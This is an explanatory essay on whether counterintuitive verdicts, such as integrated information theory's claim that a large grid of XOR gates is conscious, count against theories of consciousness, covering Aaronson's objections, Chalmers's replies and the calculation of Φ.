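# Do counterintuitive verdicts count against theories of consciousness?

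## What makes a verdict about consciousness counterintuitive

A theory of consciousness tries to specify which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like. Some theories have implications that most people find hard to believe. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether this disbelief is a reason to reject a theory or only shows that people have poor instincts about consciousness.

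The best-known example is a very large, flat grid of identical electronic components called XOR gates. Each gate takes two inputs from its neighbours and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The grid has no sensors or goals, and its computations are of no use to anyone. Yet integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is a system's irreducible causal power over itself, implies that a large enough grid has experiences. In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, attacked IIT for attributing consciousness to other simple circuits. Tononi replied that even a plain square grid would be conscious, which Aaronson discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Few people who hear this believe it, but nobody can check by measuring whether the grid is conscious.

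### Consciousness from the inside

People use the word "consciousness" for being awake, for self-awareness and for the ability to report what one perceives. The dispute over the grid is about a less demanding sense, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel made popular in 1974. In this sense, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, from its own point of view. There is something it is like to taste a strawberry or to dream, but presumably nothing it is like to be a brick. Consciousness in this sense is also called "experience". Tononi and Boly (2025) start from it too in *Integrated Information Theory*, and they stress how little it requires, since a person can have experiences that contain no notion of a self and no emotion.

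So someone who calls the grid conscious is not claiming that it thinks, wants anything or knows that it exists. The grid does nothing intelligent, which may be a good reason to doubt that it is conscious but does not contradict the claim that it is.

Each person has direct access only to their own consciousness. They must infer it in every other case, as Tononi and Boly acknowledge. We usually infer it from resemblance. Other people have brains like mine and behave as I do, so I conclude that they have experiences too. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* makes the same inference and adds that it becomes harder the more a species differs from us. The grid differs from us far more than any animal does, because it has no ancestry in common with us, no nervous system and no behaviour to interpret.

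Defenders of IIT do not claim to have a way around this problem. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Larissa Albantakis (2025), who works on the theory at the University of Wisconsin, discusses "toy models", tiny artificial networks that researchers use to work out what a theory implies. Albantakis concedes that we cannot check whether such a network is conscious when it meets a theory's criteria, and that researchers can validate a theory only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, describes the same problem as the lack of an independent consciousness-meter. If IIT is true, engineers could in principle build one, as Philosophy Now's *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* points out. But it would measure Φ (phi), the quantity IIT uses for how far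 a system exceeds the sum of its parts, so a high reading from the grid would not persuade anyone who doubts that Φ has much to do with consciousness.

### What a theory of consciousness has to deliver

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Aaronson thinks that no scientific theory could answer it, because for any complete set of physical facts, about brains or about Φ, one can imagine a universe in which all those facts hold and nobody experiences anything. If our universe is not like that, this is a further fact that nobody could have deduced from the physics.

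Most of the dispute over the grid concerns the more modest task of saying which physical systems are conscious, without explaining why consciousness exists. Aaronson calls this the Pretty-Hard Problem. In a comment under Aaronson's post, Chalmers described a full answer as a universal rule that takes any physical state and returns a state of consciousness, possibly none. People who disagree about the hard problem could accept the same rule. Some would read it as a law of nature connecting two different things, and others as the discovery that a state of consciousness is just a certain physical state.

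A verdict is what such a rule implies about a particular system. Because the rule is universal, it yields verdicts on systems its inventor never had in mind, and some of these are likely to be surprising. A vague theory is less likely to surprise people, because they may be unable to work out what it implies about a system such as a grid. Aaronson credits IIT with being precise enough to be demonstrably wrong, which he estimates puts it in something like the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness.

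### What an intuition is

People who reject the verdict on the grid usually do so before they have a theory of their own. They consider the case and judge that a mesh of gates feels nothing. Philosophers call such a judgement an intuition because it seems true when the person considers the case and is not inferred from a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives as examples that a square cannot have five sides and that it is wrong to torture a sentient being for fun.

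Philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is. On one account, it is a belief. David Lewis held that our intuitions are simply opinions, some more firmly held than others. A narrower version counts only beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them from other beliefs. The problem for both versions is that a person can find a claim intuitive without believing it. Someone may work through a paradox, decide which of its premises is false, and find that this premise still seems true.

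The rival account treats intuitions as seemings, comparable to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even after one has measured them. George Bealer thinks that an intuition is likewise a conscious episode in which something seems to be so, whatever one believes about it. Timothy Williamson, however, reports that when he considers a standard philosophical example, he finds only an inclination to believe.

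The difference matters for a sceptic who studies IIT and comes to accept it. If intuitions are beliefs, the sceptic no longer has the intuition that the grid is unconscious. If they are seemings, the grid may still seem just as lifeless, and the convert will have to explain that impression away, as one does with the two lines. The two accounts also suggest different views of how much an intuition counts as evidence. A belief that the grid is unconscious is only as good as the reasons for it, and someone who cites it against IIT is at first only reporting that they disbelieve a consequence of the theory. A seeming might lend some support of its own, as the look of a thing does in ordinary life, though it might also be an illusion.

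Williamson points out that philosophers readily call it counterintuitive to deny that there are mountains, though "there are mountains" is hardly an intuition in Bealer's sense. One reply, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "counterintuitive" here means only that we have extremely good grounds for believing the opposite. The objection to the grid may be partly of this kind. A person can doubt that the grid is conscious because every uncontroversial case of consciousness has involved an animal with a brain. This inference from known cases is shaky, since we know of consciousness only where we already know how to look for it. It would also need a different defence from a bare impression that gates feel nothing.

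### The argument and its reversal

Philosophers often test a general theory against their intuition about a single case. Functionalism, for example, holds that having a mental state is a matter of having parts that play the right causal roles, whatever the parts are made of. In a well-known 1978 thought experiment, Ned Block imagined the citizens of China organised so that together they did everything a human brain does. It seems to many people that this nation would have no experiences beyond those of its citizens, and they take that as a reason to reject functionalism.

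The argument from the grid has the same form:

1. If IIT is true, the grid is conscious.
2. The grid is not conscious.
3. Therefore, IIT is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. Aaronson and Tononi agree on premise 1, and related results make it hard to dismiss as a calculation error. For example, *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that rings of XOR units can reach arbitrarily high Φ under the current version of IIT. The argument relies on intuition for premise 2.

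A defender of IIT can keep premise 1 and run the argument in the other direction:

1. If IIT is true, the grid is conscious.
2. IIT is true.
3. Therefore, the grid is conscious.

Three claims cannot all be true: that IIT is correct, that IIT implies the grid is conscious, and that the grid is unconscious. Logic alone does not determine which one to give up, but it does limit how confident someone can be in each. If IIT implies that the grid is conscious, then IIT cannot be more probable than the grid being conscious. Someone who gives the grid a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious can give IIT no more than that, and someone who thinks IIT is 60% likely must think a conscious grid is at least 60% likely.

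Each side therefore needs support for its second premise that does not assume the other side is wrong. The critic has to explain why we should trust a judgement about the grid. The defender needs evidence for IIT that does not come from the grid and is strong enough to support such a surprising conclusion. A middle option is to weaken the theory until premise 1 fails. Aaronson leaves room for this when he allows that a high Φ might be one necessary condition for consciousness among several. The grid could then meet that condition without being conscious. But we could no longer use the weakened theory to determine which systems are conscious, which was its original task.

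### Whether, how much and what

"The grid is conscious" can stand for several claims that IIT implies about the grid, and people object to different ones. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrated information theory* that the theory offers accounts of which things are conscious, of levels of consciousness and of the specific contents of experience. A verdict can be counterintuitive in any of these respects.

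A theory can go wrong about which systems are conscious by including too much or by leaving something out. Aaronson's joke example is a theory that does both, since it implies that a bag of Cheetos is conscious and you and I are not. IIT also makes surprising exclusions. Tononi and Boly argue that present-day computers would not share our experiences even if they were functionally equivalent to us.

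A verdict can also be counterintuitive because of how it ranks a system against human beings, and this bothers Aaronson most. He says it would be fine if IIT implied that his simple circuits were only slightly conscious. He objects that their Φ can grow without limit, which would make them "unboundedly more conscious than humans are". A reader could accept that a thermostat is slightly conscious and still reject that ranking.

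The meaning of the ranking is less clear. After a workshop on IIT, the philosopher Adam Pautz pressed this point in a comment that Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*. Pautz is prepared to accept weird predictions from a theory that fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals, but he asks what it would mean for a grid with ten times the Φ of your brain to have ten times your amount of consciousness. Presumably the grid would not have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud. If defenders of IIT cannot say what this amount measures, the verdict makes no definite claim to accept or reject, which is a worse fault than being counterintuitive. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the single number with several quantities, each describing a different dimension of consciousness. High Φ would then no longer mean "more consciousness", and the unbounded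 ranking that Aaronson objects to would lose much of its force, although the grid could still be conscious.

According to Tononi, the grid experiences empty two-dimensional space, something like what a person experiences when staring at a blank wall. The idea, as Barrett and colleagues explain it, is that connected patches of the grid overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in their visual field. Specifying the experience makes the verdict more detailed and in one way more modest, since a grid that experiences only empty space need not suffer or think.

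We can also test verdicts about the content of experience when they concern humans. If a theory implied that a person smelling a rose was hearing a trumpet, that person could deny it. The grid cannot report anything, so the claim that it experiences space is no easier to confirm than the claim that it is conscious.

### Four responses

Aaronson holds that obvious cases help to fix what the word "conscious" means, so a theory that gets them badly wrong must be about something else. Tononi holds that we should judge a theory by the established facts about human consciousness and the brain, and that if it explains those well, we should accept what it implies about the grid. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that any theory of consciousness worked out in enough detail, including the true one, will conflict with common sense somewhere. The method of reflective equilibrium treats both the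 theory and the judgement about the grid as open to revision, and adjusts each in light of the other until they cohere.

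## How integrated information theory counts a grid of logic gates as conscious

IIT identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, so its verdict on the grid depends on how strongly the gates affect one another. Tononi (2004) first stated the theory, proposing that consciousness is a fundamental quantity that comes in degrees, and that infants, animals and suitably built machines can have it. The theory starts from features that Tononi thinks every experience has. One of these is unity. A person looking at a room has a single experience of it, not separate experiences of its left and right halves. IIT therefore requires a conscious system to work as a whole, and Φ measures how far a system does so.

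Φ is, roughly, how much two parts of a system affect each other under the division that makes this influence smallest. A box of a hundred pocket calculators has a Φ of zero, because it can be divided into two groups of calculators that don't affect each other. Φ is high only if the two parts affect each other a lot however the system is divided.

### Defining Φ

McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, describes two artificial neurons that are each either on or off. At every step, each one copies the other. Someone who knows only the first neuron's state cannot predict its next state, because that depends entirely on the second. Each neuron passes one bit to the other, so the pair has a Φ of 2 bits.

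The definition that Aaronson used in 2014 extends this idea to a system of n variables that all update at once according to a fixed rule. To find how much part A affects part B, hold B's inputs at their present values, set A's inputs at random, and see how unpredictable B's outputs become. This is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = H(outputs of B, given random inputs to A and fixed inputs to B)

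H stands for entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. An output that can take k equally likely values has an entropy of log₂k, and an output that cannot vary has an entropy of 0. Adding the two directions gives the value for the split:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Comparing these values directly would be misleading because a single variable can neither send nor receive much information. The lowest value would often come from splitting off one variable, even in a highly integrated system. Tononi therefore divided each value by the number of variables in the smaller part before comparing them. The split with the lowest result is the weakest one, and the system's Φ is the value for that split before the division.

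### A system with a large Φ

Aaronson's first counterexample is an arithmetic procedure. A small version has four variables, x₁ to x₄, each a whole number from 0 to 10. Arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. At each step, x₁ and x₂ both become x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and x₃ and x₄ both become x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄.

Suppose A contains the first two variables and B the last two. When x₁ and x₂ are random and the others are fixed, both of B's outputs equal x₁ + 2x₂ plus a constant. Each output can take 11 values, but the two always match, so together they carry only log₂11 ≈ 3.46 bits. The same happens in the other direction.

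Suppose instead that A contains the first and third variables. B's outputs are then x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + 4x₃, plus constants. These two sums vary independently, so they carry 6.92 bits. The table covers all seven ways of splitting the system.

| Split | EI(A→B) | EI(B→A) | Sum | Sum ÷ size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | **3.46** |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
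| {1,4} and {2,3} | 6.92 | 6.92 | 13.84 | 6.92 |
| Any one variable and the other three (four splits) | 3.46 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 6.92 |

The first split is the weakest, so Φ is about 6.92 bits, half of the 13.84 bits needed to specify all four variables. The variables' present values don't affect Φ because they only add a constant to each output.

If each of the four variables instead copied itself at every step, the system would preserve all 13.84 bits, but its Φ would be 0 because no information would pass between variables.

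The full construction uses a Vandermonde matrix, a table of weights in which the i-th row lists the powers of i: 1, i, i² and so on. Aaronson takes n variables modulo a prime number p and uses the first n/2 rows, each of them twice, as in the example. The weakest split divides the system in half and keeps the repeated pairs together, which gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂p

This is half of all the information in the system, however large n becomes. Aaronson thinks existing computers could reach an n of around 10¹⁴, at which Φ would exceed any plausible upper limit for the human brain.

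Aaronson calls the repetition of rows an "ironic little hack". If the four-variable system used four different rows of the matrix, every split would score 6.92 after division, but the undivided values would be 6.92 for some splits and 13.84 for others. Tononi's definition did not specify which of the tied splits to use. Repeating the rows breaks the tie by making the system less integrated. Aaronson took this as a sign that the definition was fragile.

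The construction also needs p to be large enough relative to n, as Aaronson stressed in a later clarification. With a small p, different weights can become equal. Modulo 3, for example, the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 1, 2, 1 and 2. x₁ and x₃ then affect every output in the same way, so less information crosses some splits.

CDs and DVDs use this sort of arithmetic to correct errors. The sum x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃ + 8x₄ is the value of the polynomial x₁ + x₂t + x₃t² + x₄t³ at t = 2, and the Reed–Solomon codes on these discs evaluate a polynomial at many points. Every output then depends on every input, which lets a player reconstruct data that a scratch has destroyed and also gives the code a high Φ.

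### From arithmetic to wiring

Tononi objected that a matrix is a mathematical abstraction, and that only a physical circuit carrying out the multiplication has a Φ. In a later post on IIT, Aaronson defended this rule because people can describe the same computation at many levels, from the movements of electrons to lines of program code, and each description could yield a different Φ. But the rule also means that a grid of gates could be conscious while an ordinary computer simulating it gate by gate was not.

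It isn't obvious that a real circuit could have a large Φ, because a real logic gate connects directly to only a few others, whereas in the matrix every output depends on every input. Aaronson's answer was to wire the gates together as an expander graph. Suppose there are two rows of n points, with wires running from the left row to the right. The graph is an expander if any k points on the left have wires to at least (1 + ε)k points on the right, or to all n of them, where ε is some fixed number above zero. The influence of any group of gates then spreads to a larger group, and the circuit can't be cut in two without severing many wires. Three wires per gate are enough, even for a huge circuit.

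An XOR gate adds its inputs modulo 2, so a network of XOR gates does the same kind of arithmetic as the matrix, using single bits. Engineers already use such networks in low-density parity-check codes, another family of error-correcting codes. Aaronson did not prove that a particular circuit of this kind has a large Φ. He admitted that one would have to "muck around a bit" to build one, but said he felt safe asserting that it could be done.

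Expanders are also hard to build, because they need many long wires and space for them is limited. Aaronson points out that the brain has the same problem, since much of its interior is white matter, which mainly connects distant parts of the grey matter near the surface. If lack of space limits Φ in circuits, it also limits Φ in brains.

### Why a plain grid is enough

The square grid that Tononi offered in reply has no long wires, because each gate connects only to its neighbours. The grid is not a good expander, but Tononi held that it does not need to be one.

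Aaronson explains this by how fast Φ grows. A square grid of n gates has √n gates along each side, so cutting it in half severs about √n links, or about 1,000 for a grid of a million gates. Cutting a line of gates in half severs only one link, however long the line is. The Φ of the grid therefore grows roughly as √n, while the Φ of the line stays small.

Lopsided cuts do not change this. Removing a corner gate severs two links for one gate, while halving the grid severs 1,000 links for 500,000 gates, or 0.002 per gate. Halving therefore remains the weakest split once we divide by the size of the smaller part. We estimate this by counting wires and assuming that each carries about one bit. The rate of growth should be right, but not the exact value.

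Grids are an inefficient way to reach a high Φ because their Φ grows only with the square root of the number of gates. McQueen takes one billion as an estimate of the human cerebrum's Φ and calculates that a grid would need a billion squared, or 10¹⁸, XOR gates to match it. An expander would need only billions, because its Φ grows in proportion to the number of gates. Aaronson adds that the share of a grid's information that is integrated shrinks towards zero as the grid gets bigger. But IIT counts the total, not the share, so a grid with enough gates can reach any value of Φ.

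### What the 2014 calculation left out

The matrix takes an input, produces an output and stops. IIT requires influence to run in both directions over time, so one could object that such a process has no integrated information in the theory's sense. Aaronson replied that feedback is easy to add by applying the matrix repeatedly to its own output, and he expected this to leave Φ unchanged. The objection does not apply to the grid, because its neighbouring gates influence each other in both directions.

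A more serious complaint was that Aaronson had used an old definition, since Tononi's group had by then published version 3.0 of the theory. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) explains that earlier versions had only one kind of integrated information, whereas version 3.0 distinguished a small φ for individual mechanisms within a system from a large Φ for the whole system. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that version 3.0 had also dropped the division by size that his construction exploited.

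Aaronson accepted that the details of his examples would have to change with the definition. He doubted that any patch could eliminate all such examples, and compared the effort to defining humans as featherless bipeds and then adding a minimum height when someone produces a plucked chicken. Tononi noted the difference but did not use it to avoid the objection. Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a PhD on IIT under Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch, agreed with Aaronson that the methods for calculating Φ contained many idiosyncrasies that nobody had justified.

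Researchers can calculate version 3.0's Φ exactly for very small networks. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports values for every network of three AND, OR or XOR gates. A network of three XOR gates has a Φ of 1.875 in four of its eight possible states and 4.125 in the other four. XOR gates therefore still count as integrated in version 3.0, but their Φ now depends on which gates are on.

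### The verdict under IIT 4.0

The current version, IIT 4.0, distinguishes two system-level quantities. Barrett and colleagues explain that the first, system integrated information or φₛ, determines which sets of units are conscious. It measures how much information the present state of the whole set carries about its previous and next states, beyond what the parts carry separately. The second, Φ, applies only to the sets identified by φₛ. It adds up the contributions of all the irreducible groups of units within the set, called distinctions, and of the overlaps between them, called relations.

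Under the exclusion rule, a set of units counts as conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it. McQueen's pair of neurons would not be conscious if it were part of a larger, more integrated system, and a large system is not conscious if some part of it is more integrated than the whole.

The rule could in principle keep IIT from implying that the whole grid is conscious. If some patch of 50 gates had a higher φₛ than the whole grid, the whole grid would have no experience. It would at most contain small patches that each had experiences, and adding gates would add more patches without making any of them more conscious.

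There are reasons to expect the whole grid to have a higher φₛ than any part of it. *System Integrated Information* (2022), which introduced the measure, shows that φₛ drops when a system has fault lines in its wiring, and a regular grid has no obvious fault line. Mayeux reports that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi have conjectured that densely connected, grid-like networks are natural candidates for high values. Barrett and colleagues state that a grid's Φ grows without limit as it gains gates, even if every gate is inactive.

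Nobody has confirmed this by calculating the Φ of a large grid. The worked examples in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the paper that set out the current version, are very simple networks of two-state units. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, accept that Φ is impossible to calculate for systems of more than a few units. Mayeux puts the practical limit at about a dozen units, fewer than the 16 in a 4 × 4 grid. The calculation has to cover every subset of the system and every way of cutting each subset, and these numbers grow exponentially, so researchers need a proof for larger systems.

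Mayeux's proof about rings of XOR gates is of this kind. Each gate in the ring reads its own state and the states of the next two gates clockwise, and it turns on when an odd number of the three are on. An XOR gate that loses one input becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss, so we can find how much information a cut destroys by counting the gates that lose an input. If the ring has at least eight gates and the number of gates is not divisible by 3, the whole ring has a φₛ of at least 4 and every smaller set has less than 4. Smaller sets fall below 4 because removing a gate leaves a loose end, so a cut can divide the remaining gates in two while disturbing only one of them.

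An isolated ring of this kind therefore passes the exclusion test in every state. When all its gates are on, its Φ is at least 2.6 × 10⁷ with 20 gates and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ with 40. The ring never changes from this state, because each gate reads three gates that are on and so stays on. A critic of IIT who wants a proved example can use this ring instead of the grid.

The ring also changes the contrast between lines and grids. Cutting a ring of any length in half severs only a few links, so its Φ would stay small under the 2014 definition. Under the current definition its Φ is enormous, because every arc of three or more neighbouring gates is a distinction, and every group of arcs that share a gate adds a relation. If m arcs share a gate, they form about 2ᵐ groups. Barrett and colleagues likewise report that IIT now associates a one-way chain of units with an experience of time passing.

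Grids should score even higher than rings, if they pass the exclusion test. A ring of 100 gates has 9,701 distinctions. On Barrett and colleagues' account, every connected patch of units in a 10 × 10 grid would contribute to the total, and there are more than ten billion such patches. (Counting only the patches that include the whole top row, with each of the ten columns extending down to any of ten depths, already gives 10¹⁰.) With XOR gates, some of these patches would probably contribute nothing, as is true of arcs of one or two gates in the ring. The claim about grids is an extrapolation, since Mayeux's proof covers only the ring.

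It is also uncertain whether, under IIT 4.0, any grid or ring that someone could build would have a higher Φ than a human being. A ring's Φ can grow without limit as it gains gates, so some imaginable ring exceeds any given brain, but that ring might be too large to build. McQueen's figure of one billion for the cerebrum uses an older definition of Φ, and no one knows the brain's value under the current one. The known upper limit on Φ for N units grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, much faster than a ring's Φ. If a network of just 1,000 units came close to that limit, no ring made from all the atoms in the observable universe could match it.

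All these results concern idealised gates that have no internal parts and whose next state depends only on the present one. Real gates consist of transistors and atoms, and IIT requires searching every way of grouping these into units for the one with the highest φₛ. If a single component were more integrated than the grid containing it, the grid as a whole would not be conscious. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has investigated how to carry out this search. They also argue that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems, because under many groupings the next state depends on earlier states as well, and the formulas do not cover that case. This is awkward for Tononi, who attributes Φ only to physical circuits, because the calculations so far work only for idealised models of them. The claim that IIT makes a grid conscious is therefore secure only if a real grid behaves like its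 idealised model.

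## Aaronson's case that a theory must get the obvious cases right

Anyone who uses the grid to refute IIT needs a reason to believe that the grid is not conscious. Aaronson offers two. The first is that we have hardly any way to test a theory of consciousness except by its verdicts on cases where the answer seems plain. The second is that these plain cases help settle what "conscious" means. The second claim is much stronger, because better evidence could outweigh our judgement about the grid if that judgement is only evidence, but not if it is part of what the word means.

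### The shortage of other tests

Aaronson said in his 2019 talk that, without an independent consciousness-meter, we seem to need some combination of logic, simplicity, and agreement with how people use the word "conscious" in relatively clear cases.

Aaronson wants a fairly short procedure that takes a description of a physical system and calculates how conscious the system is. Its answers must agree with the clear cases, because the theory that everything is equally conscious is also consistent and simple. The requirement that it be short rules out a problem raised by one reader of his first post, who pointed out that an enormous table could list the accepted answer for every clear case and an arbitrary answer for every other.

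Aaronson thinks the procedure should imply that people are conscious, and that dogs and horses are too, but less so. It should also imply that rocks, livers, colonies of bacteria and existing computers have little or no consciousness, and that a room full of people has none beyond theirs. If a theory got all this right, we could consult it about octopuses, fetuses and patients with brain damage. Aaronson does not see what else a theory could get right if it got these cases wrong.

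Aaronson compares this to ethics. If a moral theory implied that killing people for thrills is fine and that helping an old lady across the street is the ultimate evil, nobody would trust it on a difficult dilemma.

Several readers objected that relativity and quantum mechanics are counterintuitive too. Aaronson answered that physicists first checked that these theories gave familiar results in familiar conditions. For example, relativity agrees with Newton's physics at speeds far below the speed of light, and its strange predictions concern conditions people don't ordinarily encounter.

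Another reader had a harder example. Newton's first law, that a moving object keeps moving unless a force acts on it, seems false of almost everything we push, because friction slows it down. The reader suggested that something like friction might suppress consciousness in a DVD player. Aaronson replied that this would be fine if IIT included such a factor and a way to calculate its effect, but it does not. Newton's theory, by contrast, gives the right answer for a pushed crate once we include friction.

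### Continuity and temperature

Tononi objected that people once found it obvious that the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson thinks this comparison assumes we already agree on what "consciousness" means and only need to find out which things have it. In his view, research is at a much earlier stage, in which people are still trying to agree on what they are talking about.

His first analogy comes from mathematics. Roughly, a function is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. People used the word "continuous" for centuries before mathematicians made this precise. Suppose someone proposes a different definition, under which x² is discontinuous at 17.5 and 42, while the floor function, which rounds every number down to a whole number and so jumps at each whole number, is continuous. Mathematicians would conclude that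 the definition fails to capture what they meant by continuity, rather than that they had learned something new about x².

The standard definition of continuity also has surprising results. As x approaches 0, sin(1/x) swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster. Yet x sin(1/x) is continuous if we define it as 0 at x = 0. Mathematicians accept this because the definition already gives the right answers for simple functions, and because few people had a firm opinion about x sin(1/x) beforehand.

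The other analogy is a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. Its owner should replace it, because part of what we mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. We can therefore calibrate a thermometer by comparing its readings for the two. Physicists later explained heat as the motion of molecules. That explanation is far from obvious, but it still implies that boiling water is hotter than ice. If it had not, Aaronson says, physicists would have discovered some other quantity and should have given it another name.

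Gary Williams, a commenter, supported the analogy by citing the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. To read a temperature from the height of a column of mercury, we need a law that relates height to temperature. But we can't test that law without already knowing some temperatures. Scientists started by choosing "fixed points", such as boiling water, and relying on them. Similarly, we can't test a law relating Φ to consciousness unless we already know how conscious some systems are.

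Aaronson's paradigm cases are those clear enough to help fix the meaning of "consciousness". He says that you are conscious, except under anaesthesia, and that a rock, a wall, a Reed–Solomon code and Microsoft Word are not. He allows that a Word macro might be conscious if it could pass for a human in conversation. He treats fetuses, coma patients, fish and future AI systems as unclear cases, like the function x sin(1/x) in mathematics, so a good theory could surprise us about them.

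The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that a counterexample never refutes a philosophical theory by itself, because it shows only that either the theory is false or our intuitive judgements about such cases are a poor guide to the truth. Aaronson's claim about meaning, if correct, would rule out the second possibility for paradigm cases, because we could not be wrong to call x² continuous or the grid unconscious.

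### What Aaronson objects to

Virgil Griffith suggested to Aaronson that IIT might resemble Kelvin's theory of temperature. Kelvin's contemporaries would have found it strange that even the coldest thing they had ever touched contained substantial heat. Aaronson replied that he had never objected to widespread consciousness as such. He objected that IIT assigns vastly more consciousness to a grid of gates than to a human brain, and none to a line of the same gates. It is as if Kelvin's theory had made an ice cube hotter than the Sun and a popsicle colder than the Sun.

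Aaronson therefore needs a comparative premise. In a clarification to his first post, he calls it an axiom that humans have more consciousness than DVD players, whatever exactly consciousness is. If someone rejects the axiom, Aaronson will coin a new word for the quality that waking humans seem to have and DVD players seem to lack, and say that this quality is what interests him.

The complaint about lines and grids is somewhat weaker now, because under IIT 4.0 even a simple ring of gates can have an enormous Φ, but the complaint about ranking remains.

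Nicolas McGinnis, another commenter, illustrated how a theory could fit the human evidence and still go wrong in this way. Suppose someone notices that oxygen is present at every fire and concludes that fire is oxygen. It would follow that water is partly fire, because water contains oxygen. This theorist treats one condition for fire as all there is to fire, and IIT may rest on the same mistake about integrated information.

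### Matching intuitions or matching the facts

Aaronson originally defined the Pretty-Hard Problem as finding a theory that identifies which systems are conscious and agrees with common sense wherever common sense gives an answer. Chalmers commented that this conflates matching our intuitions about which systems are conscious with being correct about which ones are. He considers correctness more important, and thinks intuitions matter only as a possible guide to the facts.

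Chalmers also distinguished asking which systems are conscious from asking which states of consciousness each one has. A system that only sees and a system that only hears might be equally conscious, so a single number for how conscious each is would not distinguish them. He prefers the version that requires a correct theory of which states of consciousness any given physical system has.

IIT's defenders can therefore admit that the theory does not match our intuitions and still maintain that it is correct.

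Aaronson replied by imagining a theory on which a bag of potato chips is more conscious than you or me. Even if the world's thousand wisest people assured him that the theory was correct, he would conclude that they meant something different by "consciousness", not that he had underestimated the bag. He would ask them to explain their discovery without using the word.

IIT's defenders can avoid the word "conscious" and say instead that there is something it is like to be the grid. Aaronson would still disagree, which suggests that the dispute is about the grid and not about the word "conscious".

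One of Aaronson's own arguments also suggests that Tononi has not changed the subject. If Aaronson called the quality he cares about "blorfness", he expects that IIT researchers would turn out to have been interested in blorfness all along. Otherwise they would not spend so much time on human brains, whose Φ is mediocre next to that of his matrix. If both sides are interested in the same quality, then Tononi is making a claim about that quality when he attributes it to the grid, though the claim may be false.

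In a comment on Aaronson's second post, Chalmers gave a more general reason to doubt that the disagreement is verbal. Some words get their meaning from the things we apply them to. "Chair" means the sort of thing we count as a chair, so we can't be radically wrong about which things are chairs. Other words seem to work differently. If one person thinks Jesus was divine and another does not, they probably mean the same thing by "divine", even though Jesus is a paradigm case of divinity.

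Chalmers thinks that "conscious" gets its meaning from each person's acquaintance with their own experience. A solipsist, who believes that nobody else is conscious, may be irrational but uses the word as everyone else does. A panpsychist, who believes that even elementary particles are conscious, also uses it that way, as does Tononi.

Aaronson responded by separating consciousness from "apparent consciousness", which is what his paradigm cases concern. By apparent consciousness he means the kind of intelligent behaviour that ought to lead reasonable people to infer that a system is conscious. He said there may be a further fact about which systems are truly conscious, but we can observe it only in ourselves.

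The grid lacks apparent consciousness, since it does nothing intelligent. But Chalmers pointed out that Tononi intends IIT as a theory of true consciousness. The grid's lack of intelligent behaviour does not contradict such a theory. If Aaronson defends his claim about meaning in this way, he can no longer use it against IIT.

A commenter named Alex Mennen proposed, as a compromise, that a theory should predict whether we would judge a system conscious if we understood it in detail and had thought enough about what we mean by consciousness. Mennen doubted that it makes sense to ask for the correct theory unless "consciousness" already refers to something definite, as it would if God had given souls to some systems and not others. Under this proposal, we could discount hasty reactions without assuming that there are facts beyond our own best judgement.

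However, Mennen's proposal does not settle whether the grid is conscious. Aaronson and Tononi both understand the grid in detail and have thought hard about consciousness, yet they disagree. The proposal also makes the answer depend on what well-informed observers would conclude. Whether the grid has an experience should not depend on that, just as my headache does not depend on what they would conclude about me.

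Aaronson eventually accepted Chalmers's wording of the Pretty-Hard Problem, partly because it was easier to state. He kept a separate doctrine that any theory that grossly violates intuition on the paradigm cases faces a "severe and possibly-insurmountable hurdle". This is more modest than his claim about meaning, which implies that such a theory has already failed, just as a definition of continuity fails if it makes x² discontinuous.

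### Heat in a single kettle

Adam McKenty, another commenter on Aaronson's second post, argued that the thermometer analogy leaves out that consciousness is unusual in being observable to each of us in only one system, whereas people could feel heat in many things before they had any theory of it.

McKenty asks us to imagine someone who can feel heat only in an electric kettle. This person notices that the kettle gets hot only when it is plugged in and switched on, and that it then gives off steam. A dishwasher also has a plug and a switch and gives off steam, so the person concludes that it could be hot. A frying pan has neither a plug nor a switch, so it seems obvious to them that it could never be hot.

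These judgements are reliable for things that resemble kettles but fail for the frying pan because the person has mistaken features of one hot object for requirements of heat in general. We might be making the same mistake about the grid, which has no goals, senses or intelligent behaviour. These accompany consciousness in us, but we don't know that consciousness requires them.

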